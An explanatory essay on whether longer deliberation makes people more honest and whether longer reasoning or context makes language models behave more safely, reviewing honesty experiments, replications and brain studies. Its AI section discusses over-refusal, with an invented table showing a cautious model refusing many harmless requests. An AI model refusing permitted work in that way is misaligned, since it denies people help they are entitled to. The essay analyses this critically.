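# Longer deliberation, longer contexts and safe behavior in people and AI models

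## What do "thinking longer" and "longer context" mean for a person and for a model?

Deliberation is thinking before choosing. Psychologists study whether it makes people more honest, and AI researchers study whether it makes language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave more safely. Safe behavior includes being honest, refusing harmful requests, accepting being shut down, and following rules given earlier.

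Experiments on people are often simple. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, gave students a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that only the student could see the roll. The students earned more money for reporting a higher number. In one experiment they rolled three times and had to report the first roll, some within 20 seconds and others with no limit. In another they rolled once, and the limit was eight seconds. Nobody could tell whether a given student had lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so when a whole group reports much higher numbers, some of its members have almost certainly lied. The hurried students reported higher numbers than those with no limit. *Does Honesty Require Time?* later repeated the eight-second experiment with 428 people and found no effect of time pressure.

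A model thinks longer when it writes more reasoning about the same request before choosing how to respond. If a user asks how to open a locked door without the key, for example, the model can answer at once, or it can first write several pages about who is likely to be asking and what its rules require, and then help or decline.

A longer context means the model has more text in view when it answers, which is different from thinking longer. The question about the door could arrive alone, after a 300-page manual, or at the end of a day-long conversation, and the model may think for just as long in each case.

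### How psychologists vary deliberation

Researchers cannot see how hard a person is thinking, so they change the conditions and assume that the thinking changes too. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) pooled 73 experiments on lying for gain and sorted them by method. Fourteen used time pressure, as in the die-roll study. Seven used cognitive load, which means that participants hold something in memory while they decide, such as a seven-digit number, when the comparison group has to remember only three digits. Thirty, the largest group, used depletion, in which participants first do a tiring task, or go without sleep or food, on the theory that this weakens the self-control they need for careful choices. In eleven, participants were asked to recall a time when they had trusted their intuition, or were made to feel emotions associated with intuitive choice. Eleven compared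 people working in their native language with people working in a foreign one, because a native language seems to favor quick, intuitive answers.

All of these methods aim to make people deliberate less than usual. Köbis and colleagues left out experiments that compared ordinary conditions with extra deliberation, so their collection provides evidence about the effects of thinking less than usual, but only indirect evidence about the effects of thinking more. Enforced delays come closer to testing the effects of thinking more. In one experiment, some participants had to think for three minutes before choosing, while others had to choose within 30 seconds.

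The methods are also not interchangeable. A memory task occupies the mind throughout the decision, while a time limit leaves it free for a few seconds, and a quick participant may have settled on a lie while reading the instructions, before the clock starts. Some of the methods may also be unreliable. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* that depletion and priming (nudging people into a frame of mind with cues) are at the center of psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings have failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the work. Depletion and the prompts to trust intuition account for 41 of the 73 experiments.

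"Time to think" in this literature can mean less than four extra seconds, part of which is spent handling the dice. In the die-roll study, students without a time limit took about 23 seconds on average to roll three times and report, while those under time pressure took about 11. With a single roll, the averages were about 10 seconds and 5. In Cheng and colleagues' online version, the unhurried group finished in 14.1 seconds and the hurried group in 10.4.

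### Willpower or effortless honesty

These experiments draw on two rival ideas about what people do by default, without further thought. Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, named them "Will" and "Grace". On the Will hypothesis, a person who could profit from a lie is tempted by the money and has to resist. On the Grace hypothesis, the honest person feels no such temptation. Later writers have made Grace a stronger claim. In the version that Abe (2020) sets out in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, honesty is automatic and lying takes mental control, because the liar must override an honest impulse.

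In that stronger form, the two hypotheses make opposite predictions. If honesty takes willpower, people who are tired or rushed should lie more, and time to think should make them more honest. If lying takes effort, people who are tired or rushed should be more honest, and time to think gives them a chance to cheat.

*Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2020) lists the main evidence for both sides. The evidence for Will is that people are more dishonest when they are sleep-deprived, depleted or under time pressure. The evidence for Grace is that people cheat less during a demanding memory task, are more honest in some other time-pressure experiments, and respond faster when asked to tell the truth than when asked to lie. The last finding seems to me weaker evidence than some people take it to be.

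In those studies, the experimenter tells people to lie, so the delay shows how hard it is to produce a lie but little about how people decide whether to lie. Reporting a six instead of a two takes almost no invention.

Thinking can help people find excuses as well as restrain themselves, which complicates both hypotheses. Rationalization is reasoning that justifies a choice someone has already made or wants to make, but doesn't determine that choice. For example, a student might roll a two and then roll a six that doesn't count. With a few seconds to think, the student may come to feel that the six was nearly the real result. Shalvi and colleagues therefore predicted that people would be honest only when they had time to think and no such excuse.

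### How a model thinks for longer

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rough estimate. Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. According to OpenAI's documentation for programmers, which covers its current GPT-6.2 models, this reasoning usually takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Ten thousand tokens would fill about 15 book pages at 500 words a page. OpenAI shows customers how many reasoning tokens a model used, but not the raw reasoning.

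This reasoning is a form of test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. More of it generally improves results in mathematics and programming. It also lets a model consult its rules more fully. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method builds on this idea by training a model to recall the text of its safety rules and reason over them before it answers. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when results get worse as reasoning gets longer.

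Experimenters can vary how long a model reasons by switching reasoning on or off, by setting a reasoning budget, or by letting the model choose and comparing its shorter and longer attempts. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used all three methods in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

Switching reasoning off gives the sharpest contrast. Gema and colleagues did this with the setting provided for Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, they inserted an empty reasoning section so that it would go straight to its answer. Researchers can use this contrast to learn whether some reasoning differs from none, but not whether 10,000 tokens differ from 1,000. The option to switch reasoning off is also disappearing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a request for no reasoning, and according to Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, thinking is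 always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Researchers can use a budget to request more or less reasoning from the same model on the same question. Gema and colleagues combined phrases such as "think harder" with a maximum number of tokens, for instance 1,024 or 4,096. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in reasoning effort levels of low, medium and high. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest, so the researchers plotted results against the number of tokens each model actually wrote. Anthropic likewise describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Its effort setting also affects the answer and the use of tools, with fewer and terser tool calls at low effort. Longer reasoning is therefore only one possible cause if a model behaves differently at high effort during a long task.

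The remaining method is to observe how long the model reasons without intervening. This avoids instructions about length, which could themselves alter the behavior, but it makes difficulty a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both length and accuracy. Hard questions lead to long reasoning and also to wrong answers, so the two will occur together even if the length does no harm. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that incorrect answers generally came with longer chains of reasoning on tests that demand reasoning, but that length and accuracy showed no clear relation on tests that mainly demand accurate perception. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also reports that wrong answers often have longer chains, but adds that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little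 on complex ones. Length is therefore an unreliable measure of difficulty, and a researcher cannot simply subtract the effect of one from the other.

In safety tests, the hard cases are often the borderline ones. A model needs little thought to answer a request for a cake recipe or refuse a plain request for help with a murder. But a question about the lethal dose of a common medicine could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone in danger. A model may well reason longest and err most often on questions like this, and results pooled across easy and hard cases would then make longer reasoning look like the cause of the errors.

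Comparing attempts at the same question removes much of the problem. Gema and colleagues drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and averaged accuracy at each rank. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each answer's length against the typical length of correct answers to the same question. Length made little difference on questions the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions they sometimes got right, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the typical length and fell as answers got shorter or longer than that.

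Even this comparison does not prove that length causes error, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt padded with irrelevant mathematics. With five such distractions, when DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. The fall did not appear when the researchers set reasoning budgets. Perhaps R1 wrote more on attempts where the mathematics had already distracted it, or perhaps the budgets, which it followed only loosely, did not lengthen its reasoning in the same way. Any claim that longer thinking made a model worse should therefore include the method used to lengthen the thinking.

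### Length that builds up around the model

Context is everything the model has in view when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The context includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and documents, earlier turns of the conversation, and results from tools such as web search. In an agent run, where a model uses tools over a long sequence of steps to carry out a task, those results can soon take up more of the context than everything the user wrote.

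OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, or nearly 700,000 English words, and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. The input can therefore be about seven times as long as the longest response the model can write, including its reasoning.

Reasoning for too long may lead a model to a bad choice. With a very long context, a model may instead give too little weight to a rule that appeared hundreds of pages earlier, however briefly or carefully it thinks about the latest message. The human experiments have no close counterpart to this second problem. Depletion experiments give people extra work before a decision to tire them, but do not put long stretches of other text between the instructions and the decision.

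Longer reasoning can also mean a longer context, because a model's reasoning takes up space in its context. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, whereas GPT-5.6 models keep it where it is available, so reasoning about one message can become part of the context for the next. An experiment can separate the effects of reasoning and context by changing either the reasoning setting or the input while holding the other fixed.

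### Refusing more and judging better

Many safety tests count refusals, where a model declines a harmful request. Over-refusal is when a model wrongly declines a harmless request. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Papers often call it the attack success rate, since many of the test requests use a trick to get round the model's rules.

A model can get a harmful compliance rate of zero by declining every request. To judge whether longer reasoning has improved a model's judgment, we therefore need to count both the harmful requests it complies with and the harmless ones it declines. For example, researchers might give a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, first with no reasoning and then with a great deal. Below are two possible results of the second test, with invented numbers.

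| | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20 | 5 | 175 |
| Long reasoning, more cautious | 10 | 25 | 165 |
| Long reasoning, better judgment | 10 | 5 | 185 |

Harmful compliance halves in both long-reasoning outcomes, so readers could not tell them apart if a paper reported only that figure. In the cautious case, the model is more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and it makes more mistakes than before. In the other case, it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

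The difference grows when harmful requests are rare, as they are likely to be in ordinary use. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the cautious model would fulfil 10 harmful requests, compared with 20 for the model without reasoning. It would also refuse 2,475 harmless requests, compared with 495. The cautious model would therefore prevent 10 harmful answers but wrongly refuse 1,980 more requests. That trade-off could be good if the harmful answers concerned biological weapons and poor if they concerned opening locked doors.

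## Does time to think make people more honest?

Time to think does not reliably make people more honest. In some experiments people cheated more when they had to hurry, in others they cheated less, and two large attempts to repeat the best-known result found no difference. The effect seems to depend on who a lie would hurt, whether people have already noticed they could lie, and how experimenters try to limit participants' thinking.

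### The die-roll result and its replications

Shalvi and colleagues' two experiments had only 72 participants each. A single die roll is also a noisy measure of honesty, because one honest student in six will report a six. In a group of about 36, a few lucky rolls can look like cheating.

*Does Honesty Require Time?* reanalyzed the original data and found only weak evidence of an effect, even though the results were statistically significant. It then repeated the single-roll experiment with 428 people, following a plan published in advance. The new data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect on cheating as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 16).

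The researchers had departed from the original procedure by testing many participants at once. A crowded room might change how private a die roll feels, so they ran the experiment again with 297 people in small groups. Time pressure again made no difference, with a Bayes factor of almost 10.

Under Shalvi and colleagues' theory, time should help most when people roll only once, because they have no spare number to use as an excuse. Neither replication repeated the three-roll experiment.

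### Experiments in which hurried people lied less

Valerio Capraro got the opposite result in *Does the truth come naturally?* (2017), an online experiment in which participants had to report which of two groups they belonged to. Telling the truth earned them and another participant 10 cents each, while lying earned them 20 cents and the other participant 9. Half had to answer within five seconds, and the rest had to think for at least 30. According to Köbis and colleagues' counts, 43% of the 497 hurried participants lied, compared with 56% of the 516 who had to wait.

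*Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2018) identified two problems with this design. A lie raised the total payout from 20 cents to 29, so a participant could see it as good for the pair. More seriously, the screen showed participants their own group number, which was the honest answer. A person in a hurry might simply have typed the number they saw.

The researchers therefore ran a new version with 1,389 people. A lie now gave the liar 15 cents and the other person 5. Half the participants saw the other person's number instead of their own, so for them, copying the number on the screen was a lie.

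When participants saw their own number, 65.5% of the hurried group told the truth, compared with 56.8% of those who had to wait. When they saw the other person's number, the figures were 72.5% and 69.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hurried people can't just have been copying the number they saw, because that would have made them less honest in the second case. But if honesty were simply people's first impulse, hurry should have increased it about equally in both cases, and the effect may have been smaller in the second.

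The time limit was also loose. Only 8.4% of the hurried participants answered within five seconds, and their average was 10.5 seconds. The experiment had no group that answered at its own pace, so the gap could mean either that hurrying makes people more honest or that being forced to wait makes them less honest.

In an experiment by Gunia and colleagues (2012), an enforced wait had the opposite effect, although a lie again cost another participant money. Of the 34 people who had to choose within 30 seconds, 15 lied (44%), compared with four of the 30 who had to think for three minutes (13%). This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that reflection promotes honesty, and three minutes is far longer than the other experiments allowed. But the experiment was so small that if five of the hurried liars had told the truth, the rate of lying in their group would have fallen from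 44% to 29%.

Occupying people's minds can also make them more honest. In one of the experiments that Köbis and colleagues cite as evidence for intuitive honesty, 173 people rolled a die three times while remembering either two or eight letters. They learned only after the last roll that the first one would determine their pay, which made it hard to plan a lie. People remembering two letters reported an average roll of 4.24, while those remembering eight reported 3.60, close to the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Both groups took about seven seconds to report, so a difference in time cannot explain the result.

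*Cognitive load promotes honesty* followed this with three experiments, in which 40, 46 and 66 people each rolled a die many times. In the first, people reported lower numbers when they had more letters to remember. However, they earned money for a roll only if they remembered the right letter, so a lie was less likely to earn them anything when the memory task was hard. The second experiment removed this problem and still found less lying under heavy load. In the third, load had no overall effect. It reduced lying when people could lie to gain money but increased it when they could lie to avoid losing money, a reversal the researchers had not predicted.

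### Noticing the chance to lie

Hurried people may tell the truth because they haven't realized they could lie. Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017), in *Deception under Time Pressure*, tested this with students in Munich. Each student privately drew an income of 4 or 10 euros on a computer, without knowing they would have to report it. The computer then asked for the amount and paid whatever the student reported. One group had eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait 60 seconds first.

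Among the 305 students who had drawn the low income and answered in time, 23% of the hurried group claimed the high income, compared with 35% of those who had waited, so time pressure cut false reports by about a third.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had realized they were free to give whichever answer served them best. 40% of the hurried students said yes, compared with 65% of the others. Among those who had realized it, 49% of the hurried students and 47% of the others had lied. Time pressure seems to have kept some students from noticing the opportunity to lie, but to have made no difference to whether those who noticed it lied.

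This explanation relies on what students said about themselves after choosing, and a student who had just lied might not answer candidly. The researchers therefore checked the students who had drawn the high income and had nothing to hide. The gap was similar among these students, with 43% aware under time pressure and 61% after a wait.

The hurried students then got an unexpected chance to change their report after a 60-second break, and the share of false reports rose from 23% to 49%. More than a third of those who had been honest now lied, while almost none of the liars became honest. Part of this rise probably comes from the offer itself, which signals that another answer is possible. Students who had 60 seconds from the start lied less often, at 35%.

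If Konrad and colleagues are right, time pressure should matter less when people know about the temptation beforehand. That may be why time pressure made no difference in the die-roll replications, where participants could decide on a lie before the timer started.

The table below gives the share of liars in each experiment that compared a quick choice with an enforced wait.

| | People | Quick choice | Enforced wait | Lied when quick | Lied after waiting |
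|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunia and colleagues | 64 | within 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 44% | 13% |
| Capraro's 2017 experiment | 1,013 | 5 seconds | at least 30 seconds | 43% | 56% |
| Capraro and colleagues, own number shown | 705 | 5 seconds | at least 30 seconds | 35% | 43% |
| Capraro and colleagues, other number shown | 684 | 5 seconds | at least 30 seconds | 28% | 30% |
| Konrad and colleagues | 305 | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 23% | 35% |

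Some researchers measure how long people choose to take before answering, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Among the hurried students in Munich, liars took 5.9 seconds on average and honest students 5.4, which suggests that lying takes more thought. By contrast, *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios* reports that in ambiguous situations, people who more often chose in their own interest answered faster. People tend to answer quickly when one option looks clearly better to them, so a fast answer may reflect a strong preference rather than a lack of deliberation.

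### What 73 experiments show together

The broadest study of this question is a meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues. They used 73 experiments with 12,711 people to test whether intuition changes how many people lie, and 50 experiments with 6,473 people to test whether it changes how much they lie. They counted any method of making people deliberate less as promoting intuition, from time limits to tiring tasks.

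The researchers divided the 73 experiments by victim. In 57, a lie hurt only something abstract, such as the research budget. In the other 16, it hurt a specific person, usually another participant.

When the victim was abstract, relying on intuition increased lying. The average effect on the number of liars was a log odds ratio of 0.38, which multiplies the odds of lying by 1.46. If 40% of people lie when they can think normally, about 49% would lie when relying on intuition. The average size of people's lies also rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.26).

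When the victim was a concrete person, intuition had no significant effect on lying. The log odds ratio was -0.04, which would lower the share of liars from, say, 40% to 39%. Köbis and colleagues suggest that two impulses cancel out, a selfish one to take the money and a social one to avoid hurting somebody.

Effects vary widely around these averages. For abstract victims, the researchers estimate that the true effects of most experiments lie between a log odds ratio of -0.86 and one of 1.63. If 40% of people would otherwise lie, as in the earlier example, making them rely on intuition could leave between 22% and 77% lying, so even the direction of a new experiment's result can't be safely predicted.

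The evidence that the victim matters is also weaker than it looks from the two averages. Two effects may not reliably differ even when only one is significant, so the researchers tested the difference directly. It fell just short of the usual significance threshold for the number of liars (p = 0.052) and just met it for the size of lies (p = 0.047). Only five of the experiments involved concrete victims.

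The difference was much clearer among the seven most precise experiments, where intuition increased lying to abstract victims and reduced lying to concrete ones. But Capraro and his colleagues ran all four of the concrete-victim experiments among those seven. A rough recalculation from the published effects shows slightly more lying under intuition in the 12 other concrete-victim experiments, though not reliably. The evidence that intuition makes people more honest towards concrete victims therefore depends heavily on one research team.

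The meta-analysis also provides less evidence about time than its title might suggest, since only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure. The most precise of the abstract-victim experiments compared languages instead, and an estimated 51% of people lied when working in their native language, compared with 32% in a foreign one. Perhaps a foreign language makes people think harder, but it may also change how they feel about the task or how easily a false answer comes to mind. In several of the larger time-pressure experiments, including those by Capraro and by Konrad and colleagues, hurried people lied less.

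### Missing and doubtful experiments

Meta-analyses can mislead when studies that found no effect go unpublished. Köbis and colleagues reduced this risk by asking other researchers for unpublished results, which make up about 41% of their collection. They also checked for signs of bias in several ways.

The checks for publication bias were mostly reassuring for the results on the number of liars. Published experiments were not clearly more likely than unpublished ones to report significant results, and adding the smaller experiments to the larger ones made the abstract-victim effect weaker. Publication bias would normally make it stronger, because small experiments tend to be published only when they find large effects.

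The same checks pointed to possible publication bias in the results on the size of lies. The odds of publication were about five times as high for a significant result as for a non-significant one. The most precise experiment with an abstract victim found slightly smaller lies when people relied on intuition (g = -0.14), and the average rose towards 0.26 as the researchers added smaller experiments. The true effect may therefore be well below 0.26.

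The collection also predates the large die-roll replications, so its average leaves out their 725 participants, among whom time pressure made no difference. It includes both of Shalvi and colleagues' original experiments but only a 17-person pilot from the replication team.

Depletion is a larger worry because 30 of the 73 experiments used it. Two large studies tested whether a tiring task weakens self-control, and both found effects close to zero. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Both studies measured self-control, not honesty, but if a short tiring task barely affects self-control, it is unlikely to make people much more dishonest by weakening their self-control.

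Experiments on lost sleep or hunger are more trustworthy on this point, because a night without sleep clearly impairs thinking. But sleepless people are also irritable and may care less about the experiment, so a rise in cheating may not come from a lack of deliberation.

There is further reason to doubt four of the depletion experiments. Three by Gino and colleagues (2011) and one by Mead and colleagues (2009) found that depletion multiplied the odds of lying by about three to four, far above the average effect. Harvard later concluded that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote both papers, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Leaving out these four experiments changes the meta-analysis little. When recalculated from the published effects, the log odds ratio for abstract victims falls from 0.38 to about 0.32. An effect of that size would raise the share of liars from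 40% to 48%, instead of 49%.

The result does not depend on those four experiments, but it could still depend on the depletion studies as a whole. The abstract-victim finding is best treated as evidence that tired, distracted or hurried people sometimes cheat more when the victim is a faceless institution, but it is poor evidence that giving them extra time would stop them.

### The same question about cooperation and moral dilemmas

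Researchers have used the same methods to study other moral choices, with similarly fragile results. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments on whether intuition makes people more cooperative, for example when they decide how much money to put into a shared pot. They found a small positive effect overall, but no detectable effect without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Participants in those six may have cooperated because they guessed that the experimenters wanted them to.

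In the standard example of a moral dilemma, people decide whether to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five. An influential theory predicts that deliberation makes people more willing to sacrifice the one. Across 68 experiments with 14,003 people, the average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny (g = 0.06) and not statistically significant. After a correction for publication bias, it was g = -0.02.

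These results may not apply to honesty, because trolley dilemmas give people no financial incentive to choose the wrong answer. But they suggest we should be cautious about any single experiment in which a few seconds more or less of thinking time appear to change people's morals.

### Evidence since 2024

In a more recent review, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) also holds that the victim matters but explains why differently. He combined experiments on truth-telling with others on cooperation, altruism and fairness, and concludes that intuition favors habits of self-preservation. He argues that people instinctively avoid being harmed and avoid harming others, especially when harming others might put themselves at risk. On this account, a hurried person might be more careful about cheating a colleague who could retaliate than about cheating a stranger online.

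Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, ran an experiment with 80 Chinese adolescents that varied both the time to think and whether a lie cost someone else money. Participants earned money whenever they claimed to have found three differences between two pictures. Some pairs had only one or two differences, so claiming three was a lie or a mistake. For each pair, participants answered first within 1.2 seconds, while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and then again after at least three seconds of thought. In one round, a successful claim took the reward away from another person, and in the other, nobody else lost anything.

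When a false claim made another person lose money, participants made false claims 35% of the time when answering quickly and 40.5% of the time after thinking. When nobody else lost money, they did so 50.5% of the time when answering quickly and 47% after thinking. Both differences were statistically significant and fit the pattern Köbis and colleagues proposed, in which quick answers are more honest when somebody would suffer and less honest when nobody would. The drop from 50.5% to 47% came only from adolescents already classed as dishonest, while those classed as honest made slightly more false claims after thinking.

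The experiment's results are consistent with the theory but don't test it strongly. Yin and Zhang chose their 80 participants from the two extremes of a group of 481, using a personality questionnaire and a separate chance to cheat, so the averages do not describe typical teenagers. Everyone also gave the quick answer first and the considered answer second, after another look at the same pictures. Some of the change may come from that second look, or from wanting to stay consistent with the first answer. Having different people give the quick and the considered answers would remove both of these influences.

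## Why does reflection make some people honest and give others excuses?

When a lie cost nobody else money, the dishonest adolescents in Yin and Zhang's experiment became more honest after thinking, and the honest ones became slightly less honest. Speer and colleagues had proposed a theory in 2020 that predicts this pattern. They argue that each person has a "moral default", a tendency to be honest or to cheat without thinking, and needs mental control to act against it. Control therefore helps a habitual cheater be honest and a habitually honest person cheat. If they are right, the Will hypothesis is true of cheaters and the Grace hypothesis is true of honest people.

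Other researchers think reflection mainly gives people excuses for what they already want to do. But a few experiments suggest it makes people behave or judge better.

### Catching individual lies in a brain scanner

Speer and colleagues wanted to compare brain activity during honest and dishonest choices. A die-roll experiment cannot show which answers are lies, so they developed the spot-the-difference game that Yin and Zhang later adapted.

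Forty students in a scanner viewed 144 pairs of cartoons for six seconds each. They were told that every pair contained three differences, but half the pairs contained only one or two. The students earned 5 to 40 cents each time they claimed to have found all three, and on nearly all pairs they did not have to point them out. They believed the study was about visual search for marketing, and none guessed its real purpose.

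On average, the students cheated on 26% of their 72 chances. Half of them cheated on 14% or less, and 5% cheated almost every time.

The left inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the side of the frontal lobe, helps people hold back a response. The main finding was that more activity there went with honest answers among students who cheated a lot, but with cheating among students who were mostly honest.

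The researchers used each student's total amount of cheating in this analysis instead of sorting the students into two groups, so we can work out where the relationship reverses. In their statistical model, the link between activity and cheating is 0.42 − 0.38*c*, where *c* is the number of standard deviations by which a student's cheating exceeds the average. A positive result means that more activity goes with more cheating. The sign changes when *c* is about 1.1. Since the average and the standard deviation were both 26%, this corresponds to cheating on about 55% of the chances. Only a minority of the students can have cheated that often. For the rest, more control seems to have gone with more cheating, so the Grace hypothesis describes most of this sample.

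In a later analysis of the same 40 students, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) separated cheaters from honest students at the median of 10 cheated answers. A student who cheated 11 times therefore counted as a cheater, despite answering honestly on 85% of the chances to cheat. It is odd to describe such a student's honesty as an exception to a default of cheating.

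Abe had asked whether overriding a "good" default looks the same in the brain as overriding a "bad" one, and that analysis showed that it doesn't. Using only the pattern of activity within the region, a computer program could tell a cheater's honest choices from an honest person's cheating with 78% accuracy. Perhaps the region registers whether a choice breaks a moral rule. Or perhaps the two groups are resisting different impulses, the desire for money in cheaters and the wish to think well of themselves in honest people.

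### What the scans leave open

Brain imaging of this kind is correlational. The activity may help people override their default, or it may only be a response to making a rare choice. Honest answers are rare for a heavy cheater and false ones are rare for an honest person, so both explanations could fit the results.

The way the researchers selected the region also makes the result look stronger than it is. They searched the whole brain for places where the difference in activity between honest and dishonest choices varied with how much a person cheated. They did not correct for the large number of places they examined. They then kept the places that overlapped with a map of control-related areas from earlier studies, and tested much the same relationship again in the same 40 people. A region selected partly by luck will tend to pass the second test too.

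Another problem is reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from where brain activity occurs. One brain region can take part in several processes, so activity in the inferior frontal gyrus does not prove that a person is exercising control. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*, addressed this by recording electrical activity from the scalp during the spot-the-difference game and the Stroop task, which reliably demands control. In the Stroop task, people must name the ink color of a word, such as "red" printed in blue, while ignoring the word's meaning.

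Speer and colleagues found that the electrical pattern from the Stroop task reappeared when people had a chance to cheat. According to the Society for Neuroscience, stronger theta waves, a rhythm associated with control, meant people were more likely to go against their default. This is better evidence that control is involved, but it still doesn't show that control changes what people choose.

### A test with ice water

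To show that control matters, researchers have to change it and see whether honesty changes too. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, tried this with stress, which appears to weaken control.

First, 120 students played a round of the spot-the-difference game, and each student's cheating in that round served as a measure of their default. Students randomly assigned to the stress group then held a hand in ice water and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17, while an unsympathetic experimenter pointed out their mistakes and a camera appeared to film them. The other students put a hand in lukewarm water and counted to 25. Everyone then played a second round.

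The main analysis left out the most honest tenth and the most dishonest tenth of students, who had little room to become more extreme. Among the remaining 96, average cheating rose from 39% to 43% in the stress group and barely changed in the other group (44% to 43%). The effect of stress depended on students' earlier behavior. Frequent cheaters cheated more after stress than similar unstressed students, while very honest students cheated slightly less.

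When the researchers included all 120 students in the analysis, stress mainly affected the cheaters. The experiment therefore reasonably supports the idea that cheaters rely on control to be honest, but only weakly supports the idea that honest people rely on control to cheat. The researchers also did not measure control or check that the students were stressed, for example by measuring their heart rate. Students who had just endured ice water and criticism might instead have cheated more because they felt owed something.

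The two experiments also put the cutoff for a dishonest default in different places. In the stress experiment, the published model implies that stress increased cheating for anyone who had cheated on more than roughly 30% of their chances. In the scanner experiment, the turning point was about 55%. A student who cheated 40% of the time would therefore need control to be honest according to the first model, but to cheat according to the second. Both figures are rough and the samples differed, but a theory about people's defaults needs a way to identify them that stays the same across samples.

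### Cheating without feeling like a cheat

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) offered a different explanation of why people cheat a little but rarely as much as they could. They proposed that people cheat for money only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, which they called self-concept maintenance. If so, a reminder of morality should reduce cheating by making a small lie harder to overlook.

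In one experiment, 229 people first tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to solve number puzzles, knowing that two people chosen at random would earn $10 for each puzzle they reported solving. Some handed in their worksheets, while others kept them and reported only a score. Those who kept their worksheets, and so could cheat, reported solving an average of 4.22 puzzles after recalling books but only 2.77 after recalling the Commandments, which suggested that the reminder had eliminated cheating.

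Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). The main analysis included the 4,674 people from the 19 laboratories that met its criteria. The table gives the average number of puzzles people reported solving. For people in the original study who handed in their worksheet, it counts only verified solutions.

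| | Recalled books | Recalled the Commandments |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, could cheat | 4.22 | 2.77 |
| Original study, could not cheat | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Replication, could cheat | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Replication, could not cheat | 3.24 | 3.20 |

The reminder did not reduce cheating. People who could cheat reported solving an average of 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This average gave more weight to laboratories with more precise results. Results hardly varied between laboratories, and the reminder did not work better in more religious samples.

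The replication is strong evidence against this particular reminder, but weaker evidence against the theory behind it. People in the books group reported about as many solved puzzles when they could cheat as when they could not, so there was little clear cheating for a reminder to prevent. When Verschuere and colleagues counted only verified solutions in the no-cheating groups, as the original study had, signs of cheating appeared. But these were larger in the Commandments group than in the books group, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Verschuere called the theory "very appealing" but said it needed more replication, in a press release from the Association for Psychological Science carried by Medical Xpress (2018).

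The broader observation that many people cheat in moderation has held up better. In the scanner experiment, most students fell between near-total honesty and near-total cheating. They also preferred smaller lies, claiming three differences on 36% of the pairs that had two but only 16% of the pairs that had one. Doubling the reward from 20 to 40 cents had no detectable effect. We would expect these results if people were protecting their self-image, although some of the false claims about pairs with two differences may have been honest mistakes.

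Excuses seem to make moderate cheating easier. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) let people roll a die three times in private and asked them to report only the first roll. The reports looked as if people had chosen the highest of their three rolls. If everyone had done that, the average would have been 4.96 and 42% would have reported a six, compared with 3.5 and 17% if everyone had been honest. People lied less when they could see only one roll. In a further experiment, people judged a lie less unethical when the false number had come up on a roll that didn't count.

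In these experiments, some participants apparently lied only because they had seen a higher number, which gave them an excuse. This goes beyond rationalization in the strict sense, which means justifying a choice already made.

### Does moral reasoning only defend what we already think?

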